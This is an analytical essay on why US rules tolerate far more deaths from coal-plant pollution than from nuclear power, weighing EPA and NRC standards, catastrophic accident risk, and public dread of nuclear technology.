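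The comparison with wind and solar power depends more on how many people Chernobyl killed. Nuclear power is about as safe as either if the accident killed a few hundred people, but clearly more dangerous if it killed 16,000. Almost all of hydropower's death rate comes from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao Dam in China, which killed about 171,000 people.

The cancer objective in the NRC's safety goals allows a reactor to add 2 deaths a year per million people living within 10 miles. Across the whole American population, coal particles caused about 150 deaths a year per million people in the early 2000s and about 5 in 2020. So even in 2020, the average American's risk of dying from coal particles was more than twice the risk that the NRC considers acceptable for people living near a reactor.

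### Limits on outdoor air

The EPA's main limit on fine particles is a national standard that caps their average concentration in outdoor air over a year, not the amount each chimney emits. The states decide which factories, vehicles and power plants must cut their emissions to meet the standard. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA must base these standards on health alone, not cost, although the states can consider cost when they choose how to comply.

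The standard is therefore only loosely connected to any one coal plant. To trace this connection, *Emissions Reductions at Coal Power Plants Continue to Offer Routes* ranked plants by how much each added to a county's pollution, then removed them from the calculation one at a time until the county met the standard. Other rules limit what individual plants emit, but Congress largely exempted older coal plants from the strictest of them.

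In 2024 the EPA lowered its standard for particles from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9 and expected this to prevent about 4,500 early deaths, according to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Each microgram of ordinary particles raises the death rate of older Americans by about 0.6%, and about 5% of people in Medicare die each year, so one microgram causes roughly 300 deaths a year per million older people. The nine micrograms that the new standard allows would cause about 2,700. Averaged over people of all ages, the death rate from these particles is still around 200 times the NRC's cancer objective.

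Coal produces only a small part of those nine micrograms today, and some of the rest is natural dust and smoke that regulators cannot remove. The calculation also assumes that harm keeps falling in a straight line until the air is perfectly clean. Still, the calculation supports Danish and colleagues' view that the outdoor air standards allow much more harm than the rules on hazardous pollutants.

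### Limits on toxic metals and acid gases

Coal plants also have to meet limits on what leaves the chimney. The most important limits on hazardous pollutants are the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards of 2012. According to EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), mercury emissions from coal plants in 2021 were 90% below their level before the standards. Acid gas emissions have fallen by more than 96% since 2010, and emissions of other toxic metals, such as arsenic and lead, by more than 81%. The standards also limit particles, because most of these metals leave the chimney attached to ash.

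Cost matters more here than in the outdoor air standards. In *Michigan v. EPA*, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency must consider cost when deciding whether regulating power plants' toxic emissions is "appropriate and necessary" (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026). The EPA must also review the standards at least every eight years and consider whether better technology has become available.

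In its 2020 review, the EPA concluded that the remaining toxic pollution from coal plants was low enough to leave the public an ample margin of safety. Henneman and colleagues estimate that particles from coal plants killed 1,600 people that year. The findings are consistent because the review covered only pollutants on the EPA's hazardous list, which doesn't include ordinary fine particles. The agency's 1989 decision on radiation from coal also left out these particles.

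### Choosing how many deaths to prevent

In its 2023 Good Neighbor Rule, the EPA chose to leave some deaths unprevented. Pollution from one state can keep a state downwind from meeting the outdoor air standards. The rule addressed this for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, by limiting nitrogen oxide emissions from power plants and some industries in 23 states.

The EPA estimated that its limits on fossil-fuel power plants would prevent 750 deaths a year starting in 2026, 310 from ozone and 440 from particles. The agency chose these limits over a stricter option that it estimated would prevent 1,960 deaths a year, about 1,200 more. Danish and colleagues use this example to argue that the government tolerates deaths from fossil fuels that it would never tolerate from reactors. They also cite a 2020 estimate that particles from all fossil-fuel power plants kill 10,200 Americans a year.

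The comparison is fair but incomplete, and the EPA was not simply careless with lives. The law behind the rule concerns whether upwind states stop their neighbours from meeting the standards, so the agency had no general power to prevent as many deaths as it could. The stricter option would also have cost more. At roughly $10 million per life, preventing 1,200 more deaths would have been worth about $12 billion a year, and Danish and colleagues do not say whether the extra cost exceeded that.

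Power plants did not have to meet even the weaker limits for long. In June 2024 the Supreme Court suspended the rule during a legal challenge, because the EPA had not adequately explained whether its limits would still make sense if some states dropped out. The EPA suspended it nationwide that November. In March 2025 the agency announced that it would roll the rule back, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules*.

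The EPA took the first step in January 2026, when it proposed to approve eight states' own plans (*Proposed Approval of State Plans to Address Cross-State Transport*, 2026). This was a large shift from 2023, when the agency rejected 21 states' plans in whole or in part.

### What else the EPA changed in 2025 and 2026

In a November 2025 court filing, the EPA also argued that the previous administration had acted unlawfully in setting the agency's 2024 standard for fine particles in outdoor air. It said the limit of 9 micrograms had been adopted without the "rigorous, stepwise process" that Congress requires, according to *EPA will stop calculating economic* (2026). The agency was objecting to the procedure, and said it still recognised the benefits of reducing fine particles.

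In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2024 amendments to the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, leaving the 2012 standards in force. The amendments would have cut the particle limit for existing coal plants from 0.030 to 0.010 pounds per million British thermal units of heat, according to the American Public Power Association. They also tightened the mercury limit for plants that burn lignite and required continuous monitoring of particles, which helps operators notice quickly when a filter fails.

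The EPA had a reasonable case for this repeal on cost. In 2024 the agency estimated that the amendments would cost companies $860 million between 2028 and 2037 and bring $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. But it put no dollar value on reducing mercury, lead or arsenic, the pollutants the amendments were meant to control. Many plants already met the tighter limits, so the repeal mainly helps the dirtiest ones.

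Another proposal, the EPA's plan to repeal its limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, has much larger expected effects. The agency's own analysis found that the repeal could cause as many as 1,100 additional deaths from fine particles and 120 from ozone in 2035 alone, as the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, pointed out. Plants that burn less coal to cut their carbon emissions also release fewer particles, so removing the carbon limits would bring some of that pollution back.

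The broadest change is in how the EPA weighs costs against benefits. For decades the agency put a dollar value on the lives that cleaner air would save. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule that loosened pollution limits for fossil-fuel turbines, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

The EPA says it stopped putting a price on health effects because its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that pollution is lower and its effects are harder to measure. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), a spokesperson said the agency still considers health effects even when it doesn't price them, and the EPA plans to resume pricing them once its models are good enough. Resources for the Future, an environmental economics institute,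 objects that the agency is abandoning peer-reviewed methods. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's approach to valuing health risks, told Newsday that using a value of zero for lives saved was "unprecedented".

The estimates are uncertain, as the EPA says, but that is a reason to publish a range. Henneman and colleagues' estimates run from 200,000 to 790,000 deaths, depending on the method. When officials compare a cost in dollars with a benefit that has no dollar figure, they are likely to give the cost more weight, even if they don't intend to.

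The NRC's July 2026 proposal, by contrast, keeps a value of about $10 million for each cancer death that the linear model predicts, including deaths from radiation doses too small for any study to detect an effect. Another federal agency has stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from particles, although the evidence that particles kill is much stronger.

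## Can the risk of a rare catastrophe justify the gap?

The risk of a catastrophe is a good reason to set demanding accident rules for reactors, but it cannot justify the whole gap. Coal is usually estimated to cause 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. A reactor that only just met the NRC's target for large releases would match that only if each accident killed about 19 million people. The comparison is much closer for American coal plants in 2020, and counting the cost of abandoned land or giving extra weight to large disasters could make up the difference. Neither argument supports tight limits on routine radiation.

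### How regulators studied the worst case

American officials studied catastrophic nuclear accidents before the country had a large nuclear power plant. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740, examined the worst possible accident at a reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. The imagined reactor produced 500 megawatts of heat, or less than 200 megawatts of electricity. Analysts estimated that the accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. It could also contaminate up to 150,000 square miles, an area about the size of Montana, as the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007) pointed out. A 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion.

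The commission judged such an accident extremely unlikely, but its analysts had not properly calculated the probability. The public therefore learned how bad an accident could be but not how often to expect one. Time magazine later wrote that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument.

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit on how often an accident of each size could happen, according to the NRC's history of its safety goals. He measured an accident's size by how much radioactive iodine it released. On a graph, the limit is a line that slopes downwards, because larger releases must be rarer. A designer can plot each possible accident as a point and change the design if any point lies above the line. Beattie (1975) used Farmer's line to study where to build reactors, and suggested that a reactor that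 kept to it would pose a negligible risk to any individual.

The slope of such a line reflects a judgement about how strictly to limit catastrophes. If a release ten times as large must be ten times as rare, the limit is equally strict for large and small accidents. A steeper line is stricter for large ones. In 1981 analysts at General Atomic, a reactor company, proposed a line of the first kind for property damage. For deaths they offered two alternatives, and the difference between them shows how much room there was for judgement. An accident expected once in 10,000 years could cause 100 cancer deaths under one line but only 0.1 under the other.

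The NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, its first full probabilistic risk assessment, estimated the accident probabilities missing from WASH-740. Its worst case would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *All About Meltdowns*. But the study judged such an accident very unlikely, and estimated that other kinds of disaster were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people.

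That comparison was misleading because it counted only deaths that occur soon after an accident, as the NRC study acknowledged in a footnote. In the study's worst case, 93% of the deaths would come later, from cancer. In 1978 a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis also concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

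The Union of Concerned Scientists has made similar criticisms of risk studies for individual plants. It objects that analysts assume ageing causes no damage, that the steel vessel around the fuel cannot fail, and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do in practice.

Despite these doubts, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee told one of the commissioners in a May 1980 letter that every study it had summarised put the risk from nuclear power below the risk from coal. The two risks were comparable only under relatively pessimistic assumptions about reactor safety. The committee therefore already knew that coal probably killed more people when it proposed giving extra weight to large accidents a few months later.

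### How deadly would an accident have to be?

A 1-gigawatt coal plant that runs for most of the year generates about 7.6 terawatt-hours. At 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, it kills about 190 people a year, or 19 million over 100,000 years. The NRC's target for large releases that happen before people can evacuate is one in 100,000 years. A reactor of the same size that met this target would be as deadly as the coal plant only if that one accident killed 19 million people. If the reactor had a large release once every 10,000 years, each accident would have to kill 1.9 million.

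The Reactor Safety Study's worst case comes to about 48,000 deaths, and one of the higher estimates for Chernobyl is 60,000. To justify the gap in standards, an accident would have to be at least 30 times worse than either, and about 300 to 400 times worse if the reactor met the NRC's target.

American coal plants in 2020 caused only about 2 deaths per terawatt-hour, or 15 a year for a plant of this size. That lowers the break-even point to 1.5 million deaths for a release every 100,000 years, or 150,000 for a release every 10,000 years. Both figures are still higher than any of the estimates above, but the second is only about three times the Reactor Safety Study's worst case.

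One objection is that reactors are safe because the rules are strict, so their low accident rate is not fair evidence that the rules are too strict. The same figures can be used to estimate how far safety would have to slip before nuclear power became as deadly as coal. If every large release killed 48,000 people, a reactor would need to have one about every 250 years to be as deadly as the coal plant that kills 190 people a year. At that rate, the roughly 95 reactors in the United States would together have a large release about every three years. To match the deaths from American coal in 2020, they would need to have one about every 34 years. A release every three years is hard to imagine even under lax rules, but one every 34 years is more plausible.

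### Do accidents happen more often than the calculations predict?

By the mid-2010s the world's reactors had operated for a little over 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). If all of them had met the NRC's target of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, there would have been about 1.5. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight, or one in about 1,900 reactor-years, and concluded that the record rules out the rates the industry had calculated. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the campaign group WISE International, cites a count of 23, which is 32 times the theoretical rate, and attributes 17 of them to human error.

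The result depends heavily on which accidents are counted. The best-known accidents at large power plants damaged five reactors, or one per 3,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. But a single tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so the five damaged reactors count as three separate accidents. If the true average were 1.5 accidents over this period, there would be a 19% chance of three or more, which is too likely an outcome to refute the target. The chance of eight or more would be about 1 in 6,000. The world's reactors also include many old designs that were not built to meet an American target.

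Specialists in risk assessment also reply that many of the calculations cover only failures that start inside the plant, so they were never estimates of the total risk. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that people should not quote the results as the total risk. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* attributes 95% of the risk to external factors. It estimates that new designs addressing those factors could reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one every 300 years worldwide.

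More recent evidence agrees better with the calculations. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) found that the recent rate of core damage was similar to the calculated rates. It studied near misses, events that could have led to core damage, mainly at Western reactors of the generation now in service. There are many more near misses than accidents, so they provide more data.

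The break-even, however, depends most on how often a large amount of radioactive material escapes. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only two accidents rated 7, the highest level on the International Nuclear Event Scale. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (Ha-Duong and Journe, 2014) puts the historical chance of such an accident somewhere in the world at 14% in a random five-year period. Two accidents in 15,000 reactor-years is one in 7,500, which is higher than either rate in the break-even calculation. At that rate, an average large release would have to kill about 1.4 million people for nuclear power to match coal at 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, or about 110,000 to match American coal in 2020. So even if the official probabilities are much too low, deaths alone do not justify the gap.

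### Should a death count for more in a large accident?

So far, every death has counted equally. Many people feel that an accident that kills 1,000 people at once is worse than 1,000 separate deaths, because it can also destroy a community and overwhelm its hospitals. Analysts sometimes express this by raising the number of deaths to a power greater than 1:

weighted deaths = deaths^a

In its 1980 proposal, the NRC's advisory committee raised the number of early deaths, those soon after an accident, to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. It counted later cancer deaths one for one. The committee also suggested that operators should spend up to $5 million to avert each weighted early death and up to $1 million to avert each cancer death. Operators would then spend up to about $20 billion to prevent an accident with 1,000 early deaths, but only up to $1 billion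 to prevent 1,000 cancer deaths.

The committee wanted to encourage designers to reduce the catastrophic potential of accidents. But the commission left the exponent out of its own 1982 proposal, and the safety goals never included it.

The table shows how large the exponent would have to be for a reactor to count as being as harmful as a coal plant. Here the exponent applies to every death in the accident, including later cancers, which favors the argument more than the committee's proposal does. The two death tolls are the World Health Organization's estimate of up to 4,000 for Chernobyl and the Reactor Safety Study's worst case.

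| Deaths a year from the coal plant | Chance of a large release from the reactor | Deaths per release needed with no weighting | Exponent needed if a release kills 4,000 | Exponent needed if a release kills 48,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 1 in 100,000 a year | 19 million | 2.02 | 1.55 |
| 190 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1.9 million | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| 15 (US, 2020) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1.5 million | 1.71 | 1.32 |
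| 15 (US, 2020) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 150,000 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

The committee's exponent of 1.2 is large enough to justify the gap in only one case, where the coal plant is as clean as the 2020 American average, the reactor misses the NRC's target by a factor of ten, and every release is as bad as the worst case.

The larger exponents have consequences that few people would accept. An exponent of 1.55 implies that officials should let almost 45,000 people die separately to prevent one accident that kills 1,000. The families of those 45,000 people could reasonably ask why those deaths counted for so little. An exponent is also a crude way to account for a disaster's wider damage, which depends on much more than the number of deaths. Fukushima's radiation killed very few people, but the accident emptied whole towns.

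As the exponent rises, the largest accident outweighs everything else, until we judge each option only by its worst possible outcome. The economist John Harsanyi thought this irrational. *Confronting risks* (Vanderheiden, 2011) discusses an example in which someone in New York must choose between a dull local job and a much better one in Chicago, which requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the better job is a fatal plane crash, so a person who looked only at worst outcomes would turn the job down, however safe flying was.

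Vanderheiden agrees with Harsanyi about cases like this one, although he thinks it can sometimes be rational to give up a likely gain to avoid a disaster. He also points out that the choice between nuclear power and fossil fuels has no safe option like staying in New York, because burning coal contributes to climate change, which may also cause catastrophic and irreversible harm. Anyone who gives extra weight to disasters has to give it to climate change as well.

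### Evacuation, lost land and cleanup

Counting the wider damage directly is better. The NRC's numerical objectives don't include this damage, but in its 1986 policy the commission wrote that severe accidents can contaminate property, erode public confidence in nuclear power and force people to evacuate. It therefore aimed for reasonable assurance that no American reactor would ever have a severe core damage accident.

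*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) is the most thorough attempt to put these losses in dollars. It covers 174 accidents since 1946 at nuclear facilities, including reactors, mines and fuel factories. The cost of each accident includes destroyed property, emergency response, cleanup, evacuation, lost output and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Fukushima cost $166 billion in 2013 dollars, nearly 60% of the total. Chernobyl was second, at $32 billion.

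Nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent after the 1970s, falling to about one a year worldwide by 2014. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, probably because of reforms after Three Mile Island and better reporting of small accidents. But the largest accidents became more extreme.

The team describes the costs since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, a formula often used for things that vary enormously in size, such as personal wealth. For an accident that costs at least $20 million:

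chance that it costs more than x = (20 million / x)^0.55

According to this formula, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in cost therefore adds more to the average loss than the step before it. If accident costs had no upper limit, the average loss would be infinite. There must be some limit, but nobody knows what it is. The team thinks an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

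The table compares their average losses with coal's. The nuclear figures are the expected yearly loss divided by roughly 2,400 terawatt-hours, the world's annual nuclear output at the time. The coal figures count only deaths, valued at the same $6 million each.

| Source of loss | Millions of dollars per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, if none can cost more than Fukushima | 0.6 |
| Nuclear accidents, if the worst costs 10 times as much | 2.2 |
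| Nuclear accidents, if the worst costs 100 times as much | 8.5 |
| Deaths from coal, United States, 2020 | 12 |
| Deaths from coal at 25 per terawatt-hour | 150 |

We can check these numbers against actual accidents. The accidents' total cost, divided by all the electricity that reactors generated from 1965 to 2021, was about $3 million per terawatt-hour.

Coal that causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour does far more damage than nuclear accidents, even if the worst accident could cost 100 times as much as Fukushima. Under the same assumption, the damage from American coal in 2020 is fairly close to that from nuclear accidents. Nuclear power would look worse than American coal if the worst accident could cost even more, or if large disasters were given slightly more weight. But the coal figures leave out climate change. Coal plants emit about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide per terawatt-hour,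 so even if each tonne did only $10 of harm, the American figure would rise from $12 million to $22 million per terawatt-hour.

### How reliable is the heavy tail?

Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. They acknowledged that the uncertainty was tremendous, and under their less pessimistic assumptions the period would be about 130 years. In 2017 they published a version in *Risk Analysis* based on more accidents. A companion paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, uses 216 events and gives a range of 60 to 150 years. In a University of Sussex news release, Wheatley called the risk from nuclear power "extremely high".

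Some nuclear experts object to this kind of forecast because each accident leads to changes in the remaining reactors, so past accidents may be a poor guide to future ones. After Three Mile Island, for example, plants trained their operators on full simulators of their own control rooms. The team replies that insurers face the same problem whenever their customers learn from past accidents, and still find stable patterns. This is persuasive for accidents that cost tens of millions of dollars, because there are dozens of them, but less persuasive for accidents like Fukushima, because there has been only one.

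The "dragon kings" in the paper's title are disasters even larger than the Pareto formula predicts, which occur when an accident passes some threshold and runs out of control. The evidence for them is weak. It comes mainly from four large radiation releases, including Three Mile Island, which ranks almost level with Chernobyl on the team's scale although it did very little harm to people nearby. When the team looked for the same pattern in dollar losses, the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

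Still, a lack of data is not reassuring. Farber (2012) explains in *Uncertainty* that records seldom include the most extreme events, so nobody can estimate how quickly events become less likely as they get larger. Many people are more averse to unknown odds than to known ones, which is one reason to be more cautious about reactors than the averages suggest.

These findings don't make a case for coal. Wheatley and colleagues themselves warn that intense attention to nuclear risk after Fukushima may hide the deaths from air pollution, which are spread more thinly. The 2018 follow-up found that nuclear power did less damage than fossil fuels, even when the cost of accidents was included.

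### Which rules can catastrophe justify?

Reactor owners already have a strong financial incentive to prevent core damage, because it can destroy an expensive plant even if nobody is hurt. The Three Mile Island accident cost about $2.8 billion. In 1981, Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that this incentive could often justify stricter precautions than a standard based on public safety would. He thought regulators should check that companies act on it, and should require the features that protect the public but not the plant, such as a containment building and a site far from cities.

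Those are the rules that the risk of catastrophe supports best. Wheatley and colleagues note that taxpayers and society usually pay for a large accident, so an operator has too little reason to limit the damage outside the fence. (The owners of coal plants do not pay for the deaths from their smoke either, which is an equally good reason to regulate them.)

The risk of catastrophe justifies strict accident rules but not every additional rule, because each further reduction in the risk is worth less. Suppose a large release would kill 48,300 people and do as much damage as Fukushima. If each death is valued at $6 million, the total loss is about $460 billion. Reducing the chance of a release from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000 is then worth about $41 million a year for each reactor, enough to pay for a lot of safety equipment and staff. The next tenfold reduction is worth only $4 million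 a year, and the one after that $400,000. Assuming much larger losses would raise all three figures, but each would still be a tenth of the one before.

The NRC's numerical safety objectives also fit this reasoning poorly, because they limit only the risk to an individual. If fear of catastrophe were the main reason for them, one would expect them to limit total deaths or the area of contaminated land.

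The risk of a nuclear catastrophe has no bearing on how many deaths from coal smoke are acceptable. A regulator could require both robust containment buildings at reactors and good filters at coal plants. The risk of a catastrophe can explain why accident rules for reactors are strict, but the gap also exists because coal rules were weak for decades.

Limits on routine radiation do not prevent catastrophes. If a plant whose neighbours receive 1 millirem a year doubled its releases, they would receive 2. If such small doses cause any cancers at all, the cases would appear one at a time across a large population, as deaths from coal smoke do, so an exponent on deaths, which gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, would make no difference. An unexpected rise in releases can reveal leaking fuel, which is a good reason to measure releases and investigate any change, but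 inspectors can do this whether the legal limit is 5 millirem or 100. The strict treatment of routine doses, and of lightly contaminated waste, therefore has to be justified by the harm those doses do or by how little it costs to avoid them.

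## Is the gap a bias against new technology, or does something else explain it?

American law regulates new hazards more strictly than old ones, which explains part of the gap between nuclear power and coal. But the bias is mainly against new plants, whatever their technology, since a new coal plant also has to meet stricter rules than an old one. Other factors added to the pressure on reactors, including fear of accidents, the history of the atomic bomb, a regulator with no responsibility for coal, and scientists' much better understanding of radiation than of smoke.

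### Permission for new risks, standards for old ones

Peter Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, argued that Congress regulates old and new risks differently. A company that creates an old risk, such as burning coal, can carry on as usual until an agency sets standards that require it to do better. But an agency must screen and approve a new risk, such as nuclear power, before a company can start.

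The procedures differ in who has the burden of proof. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a federal limit on workplace exposure to benzene, a cancer-causing chemical, because the agency that set it had not shown that the risk was significant. The NRC can refuse a licence without such proof if the applicant hasn't shown that the reactor is safe enough. So when nobody knows how dangerous something is, it can continue if it is already in use but has to wait if it is new.

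Screening also costs the company more. An applicant pays for the research the agency needs and loses money while officials decide, but the owner of an old plant saves money while they delay. Huber thought this helped explain why reactors became so large, since licensing one 1,000-megawatt plant costs less than licensing two 500-megawatt plants.

Huber added that laws on old risks usually limit what a rule may cost, while the NRC need not consider cost and is perhaps forbidden to. For example, the Supreme Court accepted a limit on cotton dust that would still leave 15% of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter limit would have threatened the industry. But the wording of the statutes does not consistently favour coal over nuclear power. The NRC has had a cost test for routine releases since 1975, and the EPA must ignore cost when it sets limits for outdoor air.

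Huber doubted that fear of rare catastrophes explained the two procedures, because old technologies cause catastrophes too. He thought the main reason was that Congress believes it is cheap to keep a new risk out. An old industry has owners, workers and customers who complain when a rule costs them money. If an agency turns down a new product, the people who would have benefited seldom know what they lost.

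The history of coal regulation supports him. The Clean Air Act requires new coal plants to get approval in advance and meet strict limits, but Congress largely exempted older ones from the strictest rules. Reluctance to impose costs on existing plants is the most obvious explanation, since old and new coal plants burn the same fuel in much the same way and neither can contaminate a region with radioactivity. Existing reactors have some of the same protection, because the NRC generally has to show that an extra requirement is worth its cost.

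Huber's division between old and new is real, but it protects existing plants more than old technologies. The two kinds of protection were hard to tell apart when Congress and regulators wrote the main rules in the 1970s, because hundreds of coal plants were already running and most planned reactors were not yet running.

### Is a death count the right measure?

In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies* (1990), law professors Clayton Gillette and James Krier replied to Huber and others who thought the public was too afraid of new technology. Gillette and Krier discuss what Huber called "public risks", which large, centralised technologies spread across many people who can't control them. They argue that experts count deaths, while other people also care whether a risk is involuntary, unfamiliar or catastrophic, and who is responsible for it.

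Gillette and Krier give the example of a choice between two actions. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people scattered across the country, which is 100 expected deaths. The second has a 1 in 1,200 chance of nearly wiping out a city of 100,000, which is about 83 expected deaths. They think a rational person could still choose the first, because the second could also destroy a community.

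That seems right, but the person in the example accepts only 20% more expected deaths to avoid the catastrophe. On the usual estimates, coal causes about 800 times as many deaths per unit of electricity as nuclear power. The break-even calculations for reactor accidents also suggest that a reasonable aversion to catastrophe accounts for only a small part of that difference, unless the coal plants are very clean.

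Coal smoke also fits the definition of a public risk. Large plants produce it, the wind carries it to millions of people who never agreed to breathe it, and the illnesses may appear decades later. Most of the reasons Gillette and Krier give for being strict with public risks therefore apply to coal as well.

Gillette and Krier's other argument helps explain why regulators were not. A few companies with a lot of money at stake can organise easily and supply an agency with information. The people they put at risk are numerous and scattered, and each has only a small chance of being harmed, so few will spend time or money on lobbying. Gillette and Krier conclude that agencies left to themselves would tend to allow too much public risk. This describes the politics of coal smoke well, but it doesn't explain the gap by itself, because reactor owners are also few, rich and well organised.

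### What people say about nuclear power

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr concluded from accident statistics that Americans accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to his data and called any such ratio speculative. Starr's curve for involuntary risks was fitted to four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had no figure for the benefit of natural hazards, so he placed that point arbitrarily. Without that point, the voluntary and involuntary curves crossed. The point for electric power was also uncertain, because Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

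Even a reliable ratio would not explain why reactors face stricter rules than coal plants, because people downwind of a coal plant have no more choice about its smoke than a reactor's neighbours have about its radiation.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine scales. The scales fell into two groups, and nuclear power scored high on both. One group, which the team called dread, included gut-level fear and the chance of killing many people at once. The other was unfamiliarity, which included being new and poorly understood.

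Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in 2013 with 75 American adults recruited online, and reported the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). They used the same 30 items, which did not include coal. The closest item was electric power, and the instructions mentioned coal miners as one group it puts at risk. The table shows some of the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Scale | Nuclear power | Electric power | Commercial aviation | Average of all 30 |
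|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary (7 = most) | 5.08 | 4.24 | 2.88 | 2.85 |
| Controllable by the person at risk (7 = most) | 2.19 | 4.08 | 2.68 | 4.32 |
| Old and familiar (7 = most) | 3.73 | 5.37 | 5.47 | 5.33 |
| Unknown to science (7 = most) | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| Kills many at once (7 = most) | 5.97 | 3.65 | 6.00 | 3.19 |
| Dreaded (7 = most) | 5.28 | 2.56 | 4.49 | 2.84 |

Participants rated nuclear power the newest and most dreaded of the 30 items on the 1978 list, and put it just behind commercial aviation for killing many people at once. But its score for newness was close to the middle of the scale, and participants thought scientists understood its risks about as well as those of the other items.

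Across all 30 items, dread correlated much more strongly with killing many people at once (0.68, where 1 is a perfect match) than with newness (0.19, which could easily be chance). This counts against the idea that people dread whatever is new.

However, participants rated nuclear power near the extreme on newness, catastrophe, involuntariness and lack of control, so their ratings cannot show which of these matters most to their dread. They thought nuclear power and aviation could both kill many people at once, but they dreaded nuclear power more. The extra dread might come from nuclear power's newness, from radiation, or from the fact that people choose to fly. Someone who already dreads nuclear power may also give it bad ratings on every other scale.

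The participants also judged how much safer each item would have to be before it was acceptable. Those who rated risks gave nuclear power 64 and electric power 33, on a scale where the least risky item scored 10. They wanted nuclear power to be about 2.5 times safer, which would lower its score to about 25. The acceptable score for electric power was about 31. So they would hold nuclear power to only a slightly stricter standard than electric power in general, but they thought it was much further from meeting that standard. That looks more like a high estimate of the risk than a bias against new technology. The evidence is weak, because only 33 people answered these questions about risk, and the same method implies that they would accept 15 times as much risk from handguns as from police work.

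*Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization* (Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues, 2019) tried to isolate the effect of dread in a larger experiment with 1,226 Americans. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, participants supported more nuclear power when they compared the risks of energy sources without knowing which source was which. So the name "nuclear" reduces support beyond what the risk figures explain. But people may associate the name with Chernobyl, waste, bombs or an unfamiliar machine, and the experiment doesn't separate these. *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Deployment* (Dove, 2019), the university's own account of the research, mentions the association between radiation and cancer.

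People's political outlook may matter too. *The Perils of a Half-Built Bridge* (Leiter, 2008) describes two accounts of why the public fears nuclear power more than experts do. The first is that people rely on mental shortcuts, so they fear vivid disasters more than equally serious risks that get less attention. The second is that people's views of risk reflect their values, especially how far they defer to authority and whether they put individual or collective goals first. On this account, the same values lead people to worry about both nuclear power and climate change. If that is right, neither the age of the technology nor the size of its accidents fully explains the fear, because people disagree about the same reactor.

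Surveys also measure opinions, not rules. Huber suggested that rules can shape opinions, because people who see officials regulating something strictly conclude that it must be dangerous and demand even stricter regulation. And public fear isn't always what holds nuclear power back. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) pointed out that the main obstacle to new reactors at the time was their huge cost.

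### Where the explanations predict different rules

Nuclear power is both fairly new and potentially catastrophic, so the best test is to look at hazards that are only one or the other. The table's classification of some American examples is rough, but it shows whether strict rules tend to apply to new hazards or to potentially catastrophic ones.

| Hazard | New technology? | Could one accident kill many people? | Main federal approach |
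|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Yes | Yes | Licence in advance, numerical safety goals |
| New medicines and food additives | Yes | No | Approval in advance |
| Chemical plants | No | Yes | Risk management plan, no limit on the chance of a fatal release |
| Coal ash ponds | No | Yes | Design standards for dams, no limit on the overall chance of collapse |
| Smoke from new coal plants | No | No | Approval in advance, strict emission limits |
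| Smoke from old coal plants | No | No | Looser standards |

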